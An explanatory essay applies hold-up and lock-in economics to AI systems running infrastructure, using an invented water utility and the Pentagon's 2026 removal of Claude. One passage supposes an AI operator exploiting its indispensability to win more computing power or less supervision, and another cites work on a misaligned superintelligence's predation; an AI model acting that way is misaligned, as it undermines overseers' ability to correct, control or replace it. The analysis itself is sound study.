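# Hold-up and lock-in when AI systems operate specialized infrastructure

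## The hold-up problem and the parties to it

In economics, a hold-up problem arises when one party to a deal makes an investment that would be worth much less outside that deal, and the other party then uses this dependence to renegotiate the terms. The investor will accept worse terms up to the point at which leaving would cost less than staying. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, largely to explain why manufacturers sometimes buy their suppliers instead of signing contracts with them. The same reasoning applies to an organisation that rebuilds its pumps, software and staffing around one AI system and later cannot easily do without it.

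Such an arrangement has a principal, the organisation that relies on the infrastructure and on whose behalf the AI system should act. The AI operator is the AI system that runs the infrastructure from day to day. The provider is the company that supplies the AI operator and can change it, set its price or withdraw it. In an invented example, the principal is a water utility that pays its provider 10 million a year, which just covers the provider's costs. Moving to another supplier would cost the utility a one-time 24 million for rebuilding, testing, certification and retraining, after which it would pay the new supplier the same 10 million a year. Six years remain. The example uses no discounting, so a million in the sixth year counts as much as a million today.

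### Gaps in the contract

No contract for a complicated service can cover every eventuality, so the parties are left with terms they can reopen. Williamson (2009) argues in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, that all complex contracts are incomplete because of bounded rationality, meaning that people try to be rational but only partly succeed. Most gaps do no harm. Trouble comes when rare, large disturbances strike two parties who have come to depend on each other, and it gets worse as the contract runs longer and as more features of the service have to fit together. A water network that one AI system runs for years has a great many such features.

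*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) illustrates the problem with a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for the quantity, quality and price of its coal. The plant needs pure coal, but the parties cannot list every impurity that coal can contain. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to dig but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. Because of the plant's location, bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive, so the mine's owner can charge heavily for switching to low-ash coal.

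The water utility could face the same problem. Suppose its contract sets requirements for pressure, leakage and uptime, and a regulator later demands hourly readings of a contaminant that nobody measured when the parties signed. The utility cannot lawfully operate without these readings, and the AI operator has to be altered to produce them. The contract does not oblige the provider to make that change, so the provider can demand a high price for it.

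Competition for the initial contract gives a utility only limited protection against hold-up. Ten firms may bid for the work, but once the winner's system is embedded, the utility is dealing with one firm that has a large advantage over the other nine. Williamson describes this as a change from bidding among large numbers to exchange among small numbers, and it persists when the contract comes up for renewal. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009) applies the point to a hypothetical water system in Africa that a French company runs on a 30-year contract. If renewal is in doubt as the contract nears its end, the company has reason to strip the assets, or at least to let the pipes decay. If the government signals early that it will renew, the company has reason to let quality slip because it no longer faces competition.

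### How much the other side can take

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) introduced the measure in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. They called it the appropriable quasi-rent, which is the part of a sunk investment's value that the other side can take before the investor does better by leaving.

In their example, a publisher leases a printing press, run by its owner, for 5,500 dollars a day. Running costs are 1,500, and the press would bring in the equivalent of 1,000 a day if the owner moved it elsewhere. The quasi-rent is what the press earns here beyond those two amounts, or 5,500 − 1,500 − 1,000 = 3,000. But a second publisher would pay 3,500 for the press where it stands, so the first can push the price down only to just above 3,500, which makes the appropriable part of the quasi-rent 2,000. The owner needed the full 5,500 to recover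 the cost of the press, so at 3,501 he makes a loss, but he still does better to stay than to move. Without the second publisher, the first could appropriate the whole 3,000.

The press owner can also hold up the newspaper. A newspaper that has to print tonight has no other press available, so the owner may be able to raise the price by claiming breakdowns or unusual maintenance costs. Klein and colleagues thought this was perhaps the more realistic case, and the water utility is in the same position as the newspaper.

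If the provider raises the fee by *x* million a year, staying costs the utility 6 × (10 + *x*) million over the remaining six years. Leaving costs 24 + 6 × 10 = 84 million. The two costs are equal when *x* = 24/6 = 4, so the utility is indifferent at a fee of 14 million a year and leaves if the fee is higher. The appropriable quasi-rent is therefore 24 million in total, or 4 million a year. The total depends only on the cost of switching, but the annual figure also depends on the remaining term and would be 3 million with eight years left.

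The provider can raise the fee by at most 4 million a year. How much it gets depends on each side's disagreement point, which is what that side is left with if bargaining fails. The old fee only covered the provider's costs, so the provider loses nothing if the utility leaves, while the utility would be 24 million worse off. Staying together therefore saves 24 million. If the two sides split that gain equally, the provider gets 12 million, which adds 2 million a year to the fee. The equal split assumes that the negotiators are evenly matched, and bargaining after commitment can raise the fee by anything from nothing to 4 million a year.

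In this base case, hold-up transfers money between the parties but doesn't interrupt the water supply. The waste comes earlier, when parties that expect hold-up try to protect themselves. Klein and colleagues expected firms to keep otherwise uneconomic standby facilities, hold larger stocks, and avoid specialised investments. Hart's power plant might locate at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport. Similarly, if the utility expects to lose 12 million to hold-up later, it will reject any closer fit with the AI operator that is worth less than 12 million more than a looser arrangement, even though the closer fit would leave the two sides better off together.

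### Opportunism and the right to decide

Somebody who could take 4 million a year will not necessarily try. Whether they do depends on what Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, called opportunism, or "self-interest seeking with guile". He did not claim that everyone behaves this way; the problem arises if some people do and a buyer cannot easily tell beforehand which ones. Thirty years later he allowed that most people do what they say most of the time, and his concern was with the exceptional moments when the stakes are high. A provider that exploits one utility may also lose business from others who hear of it. Klein and colleagues regarded this loss of future business as a major reason why ordinary contracts work as well as they do. It offers less protection when outsiders cannot tell exploitation from a genuine rise in costs.

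*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) explains what gives an opportunistic party the power to hold up the other. It divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties write down, and residual rights of control, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Owning an asset means holding the residual rights over it. In the paper's simplest case, a publisher has contracted for a certain number of copies of a book and then finds that another print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover a further run, so whoever owns the press decides. Similarly, the utility may own every pump and pipe in its district and still have no say over the contaminant readings, because the provider owns the software that would have to change.

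Their model has two managers and two dates. At the first date, the managers sign a contract that can only assign ownership, and each then chooses how much to invest in the relationship. At the second date, the owner of each asset decides how to use it. The managers can observe each other's investments but cannot prove them to a court, so no contract can reward those investments. Renegotiation costs nothing and both managers know the same facts, so they always end up using the assets efficiently. Ownership changes who gets the larger share of the gain, and therefore how much each manager is willing to invest at the first date.

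Buying out the other side has a drawback. Once the power plant owns the mine, it no longer has to worry about the ash in its coal. But the mine's manager, now an employee, has less reason to look for better ways of mining, because the new owner can veto her ideas or take part of the money they bring in.

Economists still disagree about how hold-up does most of its damage. Grossman and Hart attribute the damage to the investments that people hold back beforehand, and assume that the later bargaining goes smoothly. Williamson attributes much more of it to what happens afterwards, when the parties need to adapt to a change together and fail to. For infrastructure, Williamson's version looks more worrying because the public depends on the service. A three-month dispute between a utility and a provider over a dosing rule could affect the public's drinking water, while a similar dispute between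 two firms over a print run would lose them some sales.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a more radical objection in 1999. They argued that rational parties could write contracts that prevent hold-up even if they could not describe the relevant future events in advance. Oliver Hart and John Moore replied that such contracts fail if the parties cannot rule out renegotiation. Even so, according to an essay at VoxEU, the objection led Hart to leave the theory of residual control rights out of nearly all his recent work. The dispute is about whether sophisticated parties can avoid hold-up, and it does not change the financial position of a utility that has already signed an ordinary contract.

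The evidence is broad but rather indirect. Williamson cites more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost economics by 2006, and a review that found them broadly favourable, but these test the wider theory and don't measure how often hold-up occurs. In the most famous case, General Motors bought Fisher Body, its exclusive supplier of car bodies, in 1926. On one account, it did so because Fisher had exploited a surge in demand to charge more. *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein 1988) revisits the case and treats hold-up and the appropriation of quasi-rents as the same thing. Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article on the firm started this line of work, sharply disputed the hold-up account in 2000.

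### Who could exploit the dependence

The provider is the obvious candidate to hold up the utility. To do so, it needs control of something the utility cannot replace quickly and enough freedom under the contract to change the terms of supply. Control over the renewal fee, the licence, the updates or the servers on which the AI operator runs would be enough, even if the provider did not control the pumps.

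The AI operator is an unusual party to a hold-up problem because it owns nothing and has signed no contract. Hart notes that buying a coal mine is of little use if its manager is indispensable, because she keeps her hold-up power as an employee and can demand a large raise for digging cleaner coal. Klein and colleagues make a similar point about an employee whose particular skill in maintaining a machine lets him cheat its owner. An AI operator would be in that position if it ran the plant in ways that neither the utility's staff nor the provider could reproduce, and if neither could correct or replace it in time. It would also need a way to use that position to get something useful to it, such as more computing power or less supervision. Whether an AI system would pursue such ends is a separate question. The comparison does show that the classic remedy would miss this danger, because a utility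 that bought its provider outright would deal with the provider's hold-up power but not the AI operator's.

Outsiders who control access can also hold up the utility. A government might do so through an export licence or an operating permit, and a cloud company through the data centre that hosts the system. Such a party needs no knowledge of water and no contract with the utility, only the ability to cut off something the service depends on. Klein and colleagues had governments in mind too, and called the relevance of their argument to private investment in politically unstable countries "painfully obvious". A government may also want something other than money, such as data or a political concession.

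An outsider can change this calculation in two ways. First, the ceiling of 4 million a year assumes that the utility can escape the demands by spending 24 million to leave. The ceiling no longer applies if a government can block every replacement supplier as well. Second, where leaving would free the utility from everyone, several parties may make demands at once. If the provider and the cloud company separately demand an extra 3 million a year each, the utility would stay if it faced only one of these demands. But the total of 6 million exceeds the ceiling, so the utility leaves and neither party gets the extra money.

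### Neighbouring cases

People use "hold-up" loosely for any price they resent, so it helps to mark it off from four things that resemble it.

A monopolist can charge a high price because rivals cannot enter the market. Klein and colleagues argue that an appropriable quasi-rent can arise even in a market that anyone may enter, because the investment has tied one customer to one supplier. Comparing the prices offered to new and existing customers distinguishes the two. A provider that quotes 14 million to every utility, including those that have never used its system, is charging a monopoly price. It is engaging in hold-up if it quotes new customers 10 million but charges 14 million to a utility that has rebuilt its plant for its system.

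Hold-up is different from breach of contract, which means failing to do what the contract requires. Suppose the provider promised an update by June but never delivered it because its engineers left. The provider is in breach, but it has not held anyone up because it has not demanded anything. Conversely, the owner of Hart's coal mine may be holding up the power plant while complying with every clause of the contract. Hold-up and breach can also occur together. A press owner who threatens to remove his machine mid-contract is threatening something illegal, but Klein and colleagues point out that the threat is still credible because the newspaper would suffer heavily before any court could act.

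Extortion, in the everyday sense, means threatening a harm that one has no right to inflict, whatever the bargain. A stranger who breaks into the utility's control network and demands 4 million not to flood a district is an extortionist. He has had no dealings with the utility, and it made no investment in reliance on him. The provider that threatens not to renew unless it is paid 12 million from January is threatening only to stop cooperating. The distinction is less clear when stopping would endanger people, as it often would in a water system.

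A fair price rise is the hardest of the four to distinguish from a hold-up, because a provider attempting a hold-up has every reason to present it as a fair rise. If electricity prices rise and add 1 million a year to the provider's costs, raising the fee from 10 million to 11 million only covers the increase. A fee of 13 million would include 2 million of hold-up. If every supplier faces the same increase, a replacement would also charge 11 million, and the provider could charge up to 15 million before the utility left. If only this provider's costs have risen, the limit stays at 14 million. To tell a fair rise from a hold-up, the utility has to know the provider's true costs, and Klein and colleagues warn that false claims about costs are difficult to prove and therefore difficult to take to court.

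### Non-violent predation

Hold-up is one form of what could be called non-violent predation, which means exploiting someone's dependence to take value without using force or giving anything in return. Such predation would include providing worse service for the same fee and taking small gains hidden from the principal.

A provider that raises its fee from 10 million to 12 million gives the utility nothing in return for the extra 2 million, because it was already obliged to run the water system for 10 million. If the extra 2 million paid for leak detection that the utility wanted and could have declined, it would be a sale. Hart notes that the side with the later hold-up power can also compensate the other in advance, as when a mine pays a power plant to settle next to it. If a utility accepts 12 million at signing, knowing that the fee will later rise by 2 million a year, the increase is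 part of a bargain. Klein and colleagues likewise use "opportunistic" only for conduct that the victim did not anticipate.

"Non-violent" describes the means. It does not imply that the conduct is lawful, or that the harm is small.

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) uses a simple model to study how an acquisitive, misaligned artificial superintelligence, one far more capable than people and with aims at odds with theirs, would treat humanity. He concludes that it would refrain from full predation under surprisingly weak conditions, though it could still take a good deal. Such an agent would be far more powerful than any system that runs a waterworks, but the utility's case is similar on a small scale. A provider that understands its position stops short of charging the extra 4 million a year, because beyond that point it would lose the customer.

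### Advice and direct control

A principal's exposure to hold-up depends heavily on whether the AI system advises staff or controls equipment directly. In an advisory arrangement, the system recommends pump settings and a member of staff decides whether to apply them. If the provider withdrew the system overnight, staff would set the pumps themselves in the morning, probably a little less efficiently. Under direct control, the system sends commands to the equipment while staff watch. The invented utility uses direct control, and its switching cost of 24 million assumes this. If the system only gave advice, the switching cost would normally be lower, and so would the most that anyone could extract.

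Residual control distinguishes advice from direct control better than job titles do. It belongs to whoever decides what the pumps do next when no instruction covers the situation, whether that is a person or the AI system. Some arrangements that look like advice fail this test. A shift engineer who must approve several hundred commands a day and cannot check them has the right to decide on paper but hardly in practice. Other arrangements look like direct control but give the AI system only limited control, because staff can take over within minutes and practise doing so every month.

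Placing a real utility on this scale requires knowing which commands reach the equipment without a person's approval, who can override them, and how long the staff could run the plant by hand. The classic papers on hold-up predate such systems, so they can't be used to estimate how many operators have handed over direct control, and a hypothetical utility is not evidence that any have. The degree of control may also vary within one organisation. A utility could take AI advice on maintenance schedules, let an AI system run its pumps directly, and leave chemical dosing entirely to people. The provider would then have a great deal of leverage over the pumping and very little over the rest.

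## How an AI operator becomes hard to replace

When the hypothetical water utility chose its provider, it had ten bidders and no switching cost. The switching cost of 24 million built up afterwards, as engineers connected the AI operator to the pumps, the regulator approved the arrangement, and the people who used to set the pumps by hand retired or moved to other work. Williamson called this shift from many possible suppliers to one the "fundamental transformation".

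The water utility's AI operator is hard to replace because the utility's investments depend on who supplies it. A long contract alone would not have this effect. A factory that buys electricity from one generator for ten years can buy it from another in the eleventh, because nothing in the factory depends on who generated the power. With six years left, switching would cost the utility 24 million, so a rival could match the present provider's 10 million a year only by charging 6 million (24 + 6 × 6 = 60). If the rival has the same costs as the provider, it would lose 4 million a year.

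An AI operator can become hard to replace without anyone deciding that it should, so the change is easy to miss. An engineer approves a custom connector because it costs less than a general one. A manager leaves a night-shift post vacant because the AI operator has left the staff little to do. Introductory pricing can speed this up. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) describes one such offer, in which the AI company Anthropic let US federal agencies use its model Claude for 1 dollar per user before it moved to usage-based prices.

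### Kinds of specificity

In 1983 Williamson distinguished four kinds of asset specificity: site, physical, human and dedicated. Malone, Yates and Benjamin added time specificity in 1987. Joskow pointed out that they all describe essentially the same phenomenon, but that it helps to examine them separately. Separating them helps a good deal in the case of an AI operator, because some kinds of specificity are much easier to undo than others.

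Site specificity comes from location, as with Hart's power plant beside the coal mine. The nearest equivalent for an AI operator is the control interface, the hardware and software through which it reads sensors and sends commands to equipment. A utility may have installed its pumps over several decades, with controllers from a dozen manufacturers. Engineers have to connect each one and set limits on what the AI operator may do with it, such as how fast it may change the pressure in a main. Some of this work can be reused with a new supplier if it follows a published standard, but the rest fits only one AI operator at one plant.

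Safety certification is also local when an assessor approves a particular system for a particular site. Even if a rival's AI operator runs forty other waterworks without trouble, the assessor will still want to know how it behaves with this site's pumps and reservoir.

The usual example of physical specificity is a machine tool that makes parts for one customer. A software counterpart is the search index. Suppose the AI operator consults a million old maintenance reports. To find the relevant ones, it uses an embedding model, which turns each report into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that reports on similar subjects get similar vectors. The search system then compares the vector *u* of a question with the vector *v* of each report, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

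cos θ = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The comparison works only if both vectors come from the same model, or from models that somebody has deliberately aligned. Two unrelated models put different information in the same position on the list, and their lists may differ in length. A utility that changes its embedding model therefore has to run all million reports through the new one. This mostly takes computing time, provided the utility has kept the reports. If the provider holds the reports and won't release them, the utility loses the index. Even a successful rebuild changes which reports come up for a given question, so engineers have to recheck any alarms and instructions they tuned to the old results.

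Human specificity usually means skill that people acquire by doing a job in one place. An AI operator can accumulate something similar. After three years it may have records showing that one valve sticks in frost and that demand in one district jumps on market days. If this knowledge is kept in plain-language notes, a successor could read it. But if the provider trained it into the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine the model's behaviour, nobody can simply copy it into a different model. Staff also adapt to the operator. Zaheer and Venkatraman described procedural specificity in 1994 as the degree to which an organisation has shaped its workflows around the other party's capabilities. For example, instructions that make one AI model behave reliably may work badly with another.

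Dependence also grows when people lose skills. If one in ten of the utility's shift engineers leaves each year and no newcomer learns to run the plant by hand, only about half of those who could do so will remain after six years (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), and they will be out of practice. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call the general problem the "Missing Junior Loop". Experts learn their trade partly through routine work, so automating that work also stops the supply of future experts, including those who would check the machines. They add that senior staff may speed up the process by turning what they know into training data. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how fast skills disappear at any real plant. An asset register would miss this loss, because it leaves the utility with fewer alternatives to the AI operator even though the utility has bought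 nothing.

Dedicated assets are different because the supplier often owns them. A provider might build a secure server room for one utility, or train a version of its model that no other customer wants. The provider would lose money if the utility left, which gives the utility some bargaining power. In the invented example, the provider has made no such investment and can leave at no loss.

Time specificity applies to anything whose value depends on reaching the user within a limited period. The newspaper in Klein and colleagues' example had to print that night. A water service is more demanding because it has to run without interruption. The old AI operator has to keep working until its replacement is ready, or people have to take over in between.

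### Switching costs and other reasons to stay

A customer may stay with a supplier for reasons other than lock-in. The supplier may be better, or its service may have a network effect, meaning that it becomes more useful to each customer as others join, as a telephone network does. Quality and network effects also matter to new customers, whereas switching costs matter only to customers who already have a supplier.

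A principal is locked in if it would leave were moving free and instantaneous. One that would still stay either prefers the service or wants to be where the other users are. Suppose the AI operator saves the invented utility 3 million a year in electricity compared with any rival's system. The provider could then charge 13 million a year even to a customer with no switching cost, and 17 million a year to the utility, which would have to spend 24 million to leave. Only 4 million of the utility's annual fee comes from lock-in.

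Making it easier to switch operators would protect the utility from paying the last 4 million, but it wouldn't reduce the 3 million, and arguably shouldn't, since the utility gets something for that money.

### Exit time

The switching cost of 24 million does not measure how long a move takes. A cheap move can be slow if the regulator has a queue of applications, and having a spare system ready can make an expensive move quick.

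The ceiling of 4 million a year on the provider's demands assumed that the old service would continue while the utility moved. Suppose the contract lets the provider stop on six months' notice, but a replacement takes fifteen months, three for data and software and twelve for certification and physical changeover. That leaves nine months uncovered. Suppose also that staff could run the plant by hand during the gap, at a cost of 3 million a month more than the fee the utility saves. Leaving now costs 24 + 9 × 3 = 51 million, so the provider can demand up to 51/6 = 8.5 million a year before leaving becomes the better choice for the utility. More than half of the provider's bargaining power comes from the nine-month gap. If staff could not run the plant safely by hand at all, the utility's bargaining position could not be measured from its accounts.

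Spending more can shorten only part of the time a utility needs to replace its AI operator. The utility can hire more programmers to finish the interfaces early, but an assessor who wants to see the new system handle both a winter and a summer must still wait for both seasons. A long exit time also weakens the utility's threat to leave, since leaving in fifteen months does little to settle a dispute about next week's service.

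Organisations seldom abandon a working AI system suddenly and in public, so there is little direct evidence of how long it takes to stop using one. The most informative case so far is the US military's removal of Claude in 2026.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. According to a Reuters report in Military Times, Claude became the first AI model approved to run on the military's classified networks, and staff soon relied on it to search large datasets and write software. It also worked inside Maven Smart Systems, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Developers had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to build several of Maven's prompts and workflows. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of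 its software.

Reports give different dates for the break with Anthropic because it happened in stages. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk on 27 February 2026 and allowed six months for a handover to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). He made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic was notified on 4 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later appeal ruling. The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says* gives 5 March, apparently because the news reached the press that day.

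In a memo on 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order extended to systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Davies would consider exemptions only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. The memo's deadline was 2 September, and the six-month deadline from Hegseth's announcement was in late August.

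People close to the work doubted that Anthropic's products could be replaced quickly. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). One contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system takes 12 to 18 months. Meanwhile, staff did some of Claude's former tasks by hand in Excel.

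By 10 September about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC found no clear reason for the delay (its report survives as a MyJoyOnline repost, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). The statement came 213 days after Davies's memo and 220 days after Hegseth's announcement, more than a month past both deadlines.

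The accounts don't entirely agree. The BBC's sources said that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. Michael had said that Maven was finished months earlier. Palantir may have moved its main work while some users kept another route to Claude, but that is a guess. Michael had reason to present the removal as a success, and the BBC's sources, many of them former officials and contractors, may each have seen only part of it. On 20 November, an interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses. This answer is narrower than his October statement and leaves room for some other use.

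Seven months is therefore a rough measure of exit time. Replacements may not yet have been doing the same work equally well when the department said it had stopped using Claude, so a full exit could have taken longer. Some of the delay was also deliberate, so an organisation that wanted to leave might have moved faster. Reuters found staff "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement.

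However, the Pentagon had advantages that a water utility would lack. OpenAI, Google and xAI already had defence contracts, and xAI had won approval for classified settings in the week of the ban, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The department could also order its contractors to comply with the ban. Claude's role was mostly advisory. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that a human was still in the loop while the military processed roughly a thousand potential targets a day. Replacing a system that directly controls pumps would require physical work that the Pentagon mostly avoided, although a utility would have far fewer systems to change.

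The removal took much less time than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had estimated. His estimate may have been too high, or the department may have found a faster way to get through certification. Either way, Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems "are not just plug and play".

Some of the reluctance to leave Claude came from its perceived quality rather than from switching costs. One contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model available and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. But by September, Michael was saying that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Maven may have a network effect, since some US allies use it to share intelligence, but that effect comes from Palantir's platform and would remain if Claude were replaced. Michael conceded that relying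 on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the merits of the dispute.

### Who was pressing whom

Both sides claimed they were being pressured. Hegseth said that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". According to Bot Mutiny, Michael's memorandum supporting the designation cited Anthropic's refusal to permit all lawful uses and its ability to alter the model's guardrails and weights. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. The episode made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working.

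Anthropic said it had insisted on two limits, against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government was punishing it for saying so. It suggested the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding and denied having any back door or remote "kill switch". On 24 February Hegseth had given the company three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Around the same time he proposed invoking the Defense Production Act against it. That would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a threat.

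Whether either side was attempting hold-up depends partly on which of them wanted to change the original terms. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic wanted to keep prohibitions already in its terms, and the department wanted to remove them. On that account, the department was seeking better terms, though it relied more on its power as a customer and a government than on any sunk investment by Anthropic. But CBS News describes the two limits as Anthropic's request. If the company had used the military's dependence to win new restrictions, the charge of hold-up would apply to Anthropic instead. The department's stated fear was about the future, since it had come to rely on a system that someone else could change. A principal can reasonably worry about that dependence before anyone tries to exploit it.

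The courts split too. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and found that the department had wanted to make a public example of the company. In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a broader law. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that the company shapes each new version through training, since the department can't keep using an old version indefinitely. A buyer that needs regular updates still depends on its provider even when it runs the system on its own machines.

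Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Seventeen former national security officials also asked the court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that the department had decided first and found its reasons afterwards. In mid-November, Anthropic's own challenge to the ruling was still pending.

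### Whether AI makes switching cheap

Changing AI operators requires a lot of checking by people, so it may remain expensive even if AI agents can write software and convert data for almost nothing. Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of carrying out any measurable task is falling towards the cost of the computing it uses. That alone might push switching costs towards zero and remove much of the hold-up problem. But they also argue that verification, the work of checking that the result is right, is limited by human time and experience.

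The optimistic view is strongest for data mapping and code. An agent could match every sensor label in the old system to its counterpart in the new one, rewrite the connectors, and run a million maintenance reports through a new embedding model. Engineers can check much of this work easily, for example by testing whether a program that converts pressure readings reproduces last year's figures. The same is true of some of the workflows that Palantir had to rebuild, and if Michael was right that Maven had moved months before September, the software work was fairly quick.

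Certification is harder to speed up because the assessor has to judge how a system will behave in rare conditions, such as a burst main during a power cut. Agents can prepare the paperwork and run simulations, and regulators might come to accept more of that evidence, which would shorten the process. But Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems may share the same blind spots. If the assessors' time limits the process, agents that produce applications faster will only lengthen the queue.

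Trust takes time to build for a similar reason. No one can see how a new AI operator handles winter until it has operated through one. Catalini and colleagues expect competitive advantage to shift towards whoever has the people and data to certify AI systems, with network effects in what they call "trusted outcomes". On that view, a provider with a long safety record could become harder to replace even as its software became easier to copy.

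AI agents help least with the physical changeover. An agent can plan the order in which crews replace sensors and controllers, but the crews still have to visit every pumping station and may have to wait until demand is low.

In the invented example, suppose that data and code account for half of the 24 million switching cost and that agents cut this half by 90%. The switching cost falls to 1.2 + 12 = 13.2 million, and the most that the provider can add to its annual fee falls from 4 million to 2.2 million. The provider can demand more if it can stop on six months' notice. Even if agents reduce the three months of data and software work to almost nothing, a replacement still takes twelve months, which leaves six months uncovered at 3 million each. Leaving then costs 13.2 + 18 = 31.2 million, and the provider can demand up to 5.2 million a year. This is well below the 8.5 million it could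 demand before agents reduced the work, but still above the 4 million it could demand without agents if it had to keep the service running.

Making software easier to build may also increase dependence on an AI operator, even though it is supposed to make switching easier. When a workflow takes an afternoon to build instead of a month, people build many more of them, and each may need checking when the AI operator changes. Pentagon staff were still creating workflows with Claude after the order to remove it. They were also losing Claude Code, which many of them used to write software and would have been an obvious tool for the migration. A utility that plans to use AI agents to help it switch providers should get those agents from a provider other than the one it is leaving.

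## Renegotiation after the principal is committed

Once the water utility has fitted its plant to one AI operator, the outcome of every later fee negotiation depends on how much it would cost the utility to leave that operator.

### The yearly surcharge

Let *S* be the switching cost, *T* the number of years remaining, and *x* the surcharge that the provider adds to the annual fee. Let β be the provider's bargaining share, meaning the fraction of the gain from reaching an agreement that goes to the provider. The provider has nothing to lose if talks fail, so an agreement saves *S* in all. The provider gets β*S* of this, spread over *T* yearly payments:

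*x* = β*S* / *T*

With 24 million and six years, an even split (β = ½) gives the same surcharge as before, 2 million a year. A provider that could name a final price and stick to it would have a share close to 1 and could add almost 4 million a year. If the utility could name the final price instead, the surcharge would be close to zero.

The provider collects a surcharge of 12 million over six years, and it can't collect another 12 million each time it reopens the fee. A utility that expected six annual demands of 12 million would face a total of 72 million, so it would spend the 24 million to leave at the first demand. The total surcharge grows only if leaving becomes more expensive. At an even split, each extra million of switching cost adds about 83,000 to the yearly fee. If the provider could also stop the service before a replacement was ready, leaving would cost the 51 million worked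 out earlier, and the surcharge would be 4.25 million a year.

The provider may also have something to lose. Suppose it has built a server room for this utility and would lose 8 million if the utility left. Staying together would then save the two parties 32 million in total, or 16 million each if they split it evenly. Avoiding the 8 million loss gives the provider half of its share, so it can charge the utility only the other 8 million, or about 1.3 million a year.

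The formula takes β as given, but in practice β depends on who can wait longer, who has other options, and who knows more. A provider that knows little about the utility's position can also demand too much. If the provider wrongly estimates that leaving would cost the utility 36 million and demands 5 million a year, the utility will leave. The utility then spends 24 million that an agreement would have saved, and the provider gets nothing.

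### Underinvestment

Suppose the utility could spend 9 million on valve controls that work only with its present AI operator. The controls would save 2.5 million a year in electricity, or 15 million over six years, so they are worth 6 million more than they cost. But once they are in place, leaving the provider also means giving up the 15 million. The gain from staying together rises from 24 million to 39 million, and if the two sides split it evenly, the provider takes 7.5 million of the increase. The utility would have spent 9 million to keep 7.5 million, so if it expects this, it won't buy the controls.

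More generally, an investment that costs *I* and returns *v* inside the relationship is worth making whenever *v* > *I*, but a utility that expects to bargain afterwards will make it only if (1 − β)*v* > *I*. At an even split, the investment has to return more than twice its cost. For the same reason, the utility will stop putting money into a project it has begun when the next million would return less than two million.

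The provider also loses. If it could commit to taking only 3 million of the savings, the utility would buy the controls and each side would be 3 million better off. But once the utility has spent the 9 million, the provider would do better to ask for 7.5 million, and both sides know this beforehand.

Underinvestment is hard to observe because nobody records the controls that a utility decided not to buy. Economists have therefore studied it in the laboratory, where they can set the value of the missing investment.

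### The hold-up game with AI agents

In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had AI models play such a game against each other. In their version the seller makes the investment. It can spend $8,000 to adapt a unit to one buyer, for example by fitting a seawater treatment unit to the tank walls of a particular aquarium. The buyer values the unit at $10,000 without the adaptation and $22,000 with it, and nobody else wants it. Adapting the unit therefore creates a net gain of $4,000. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the unit, but no court can verify it.

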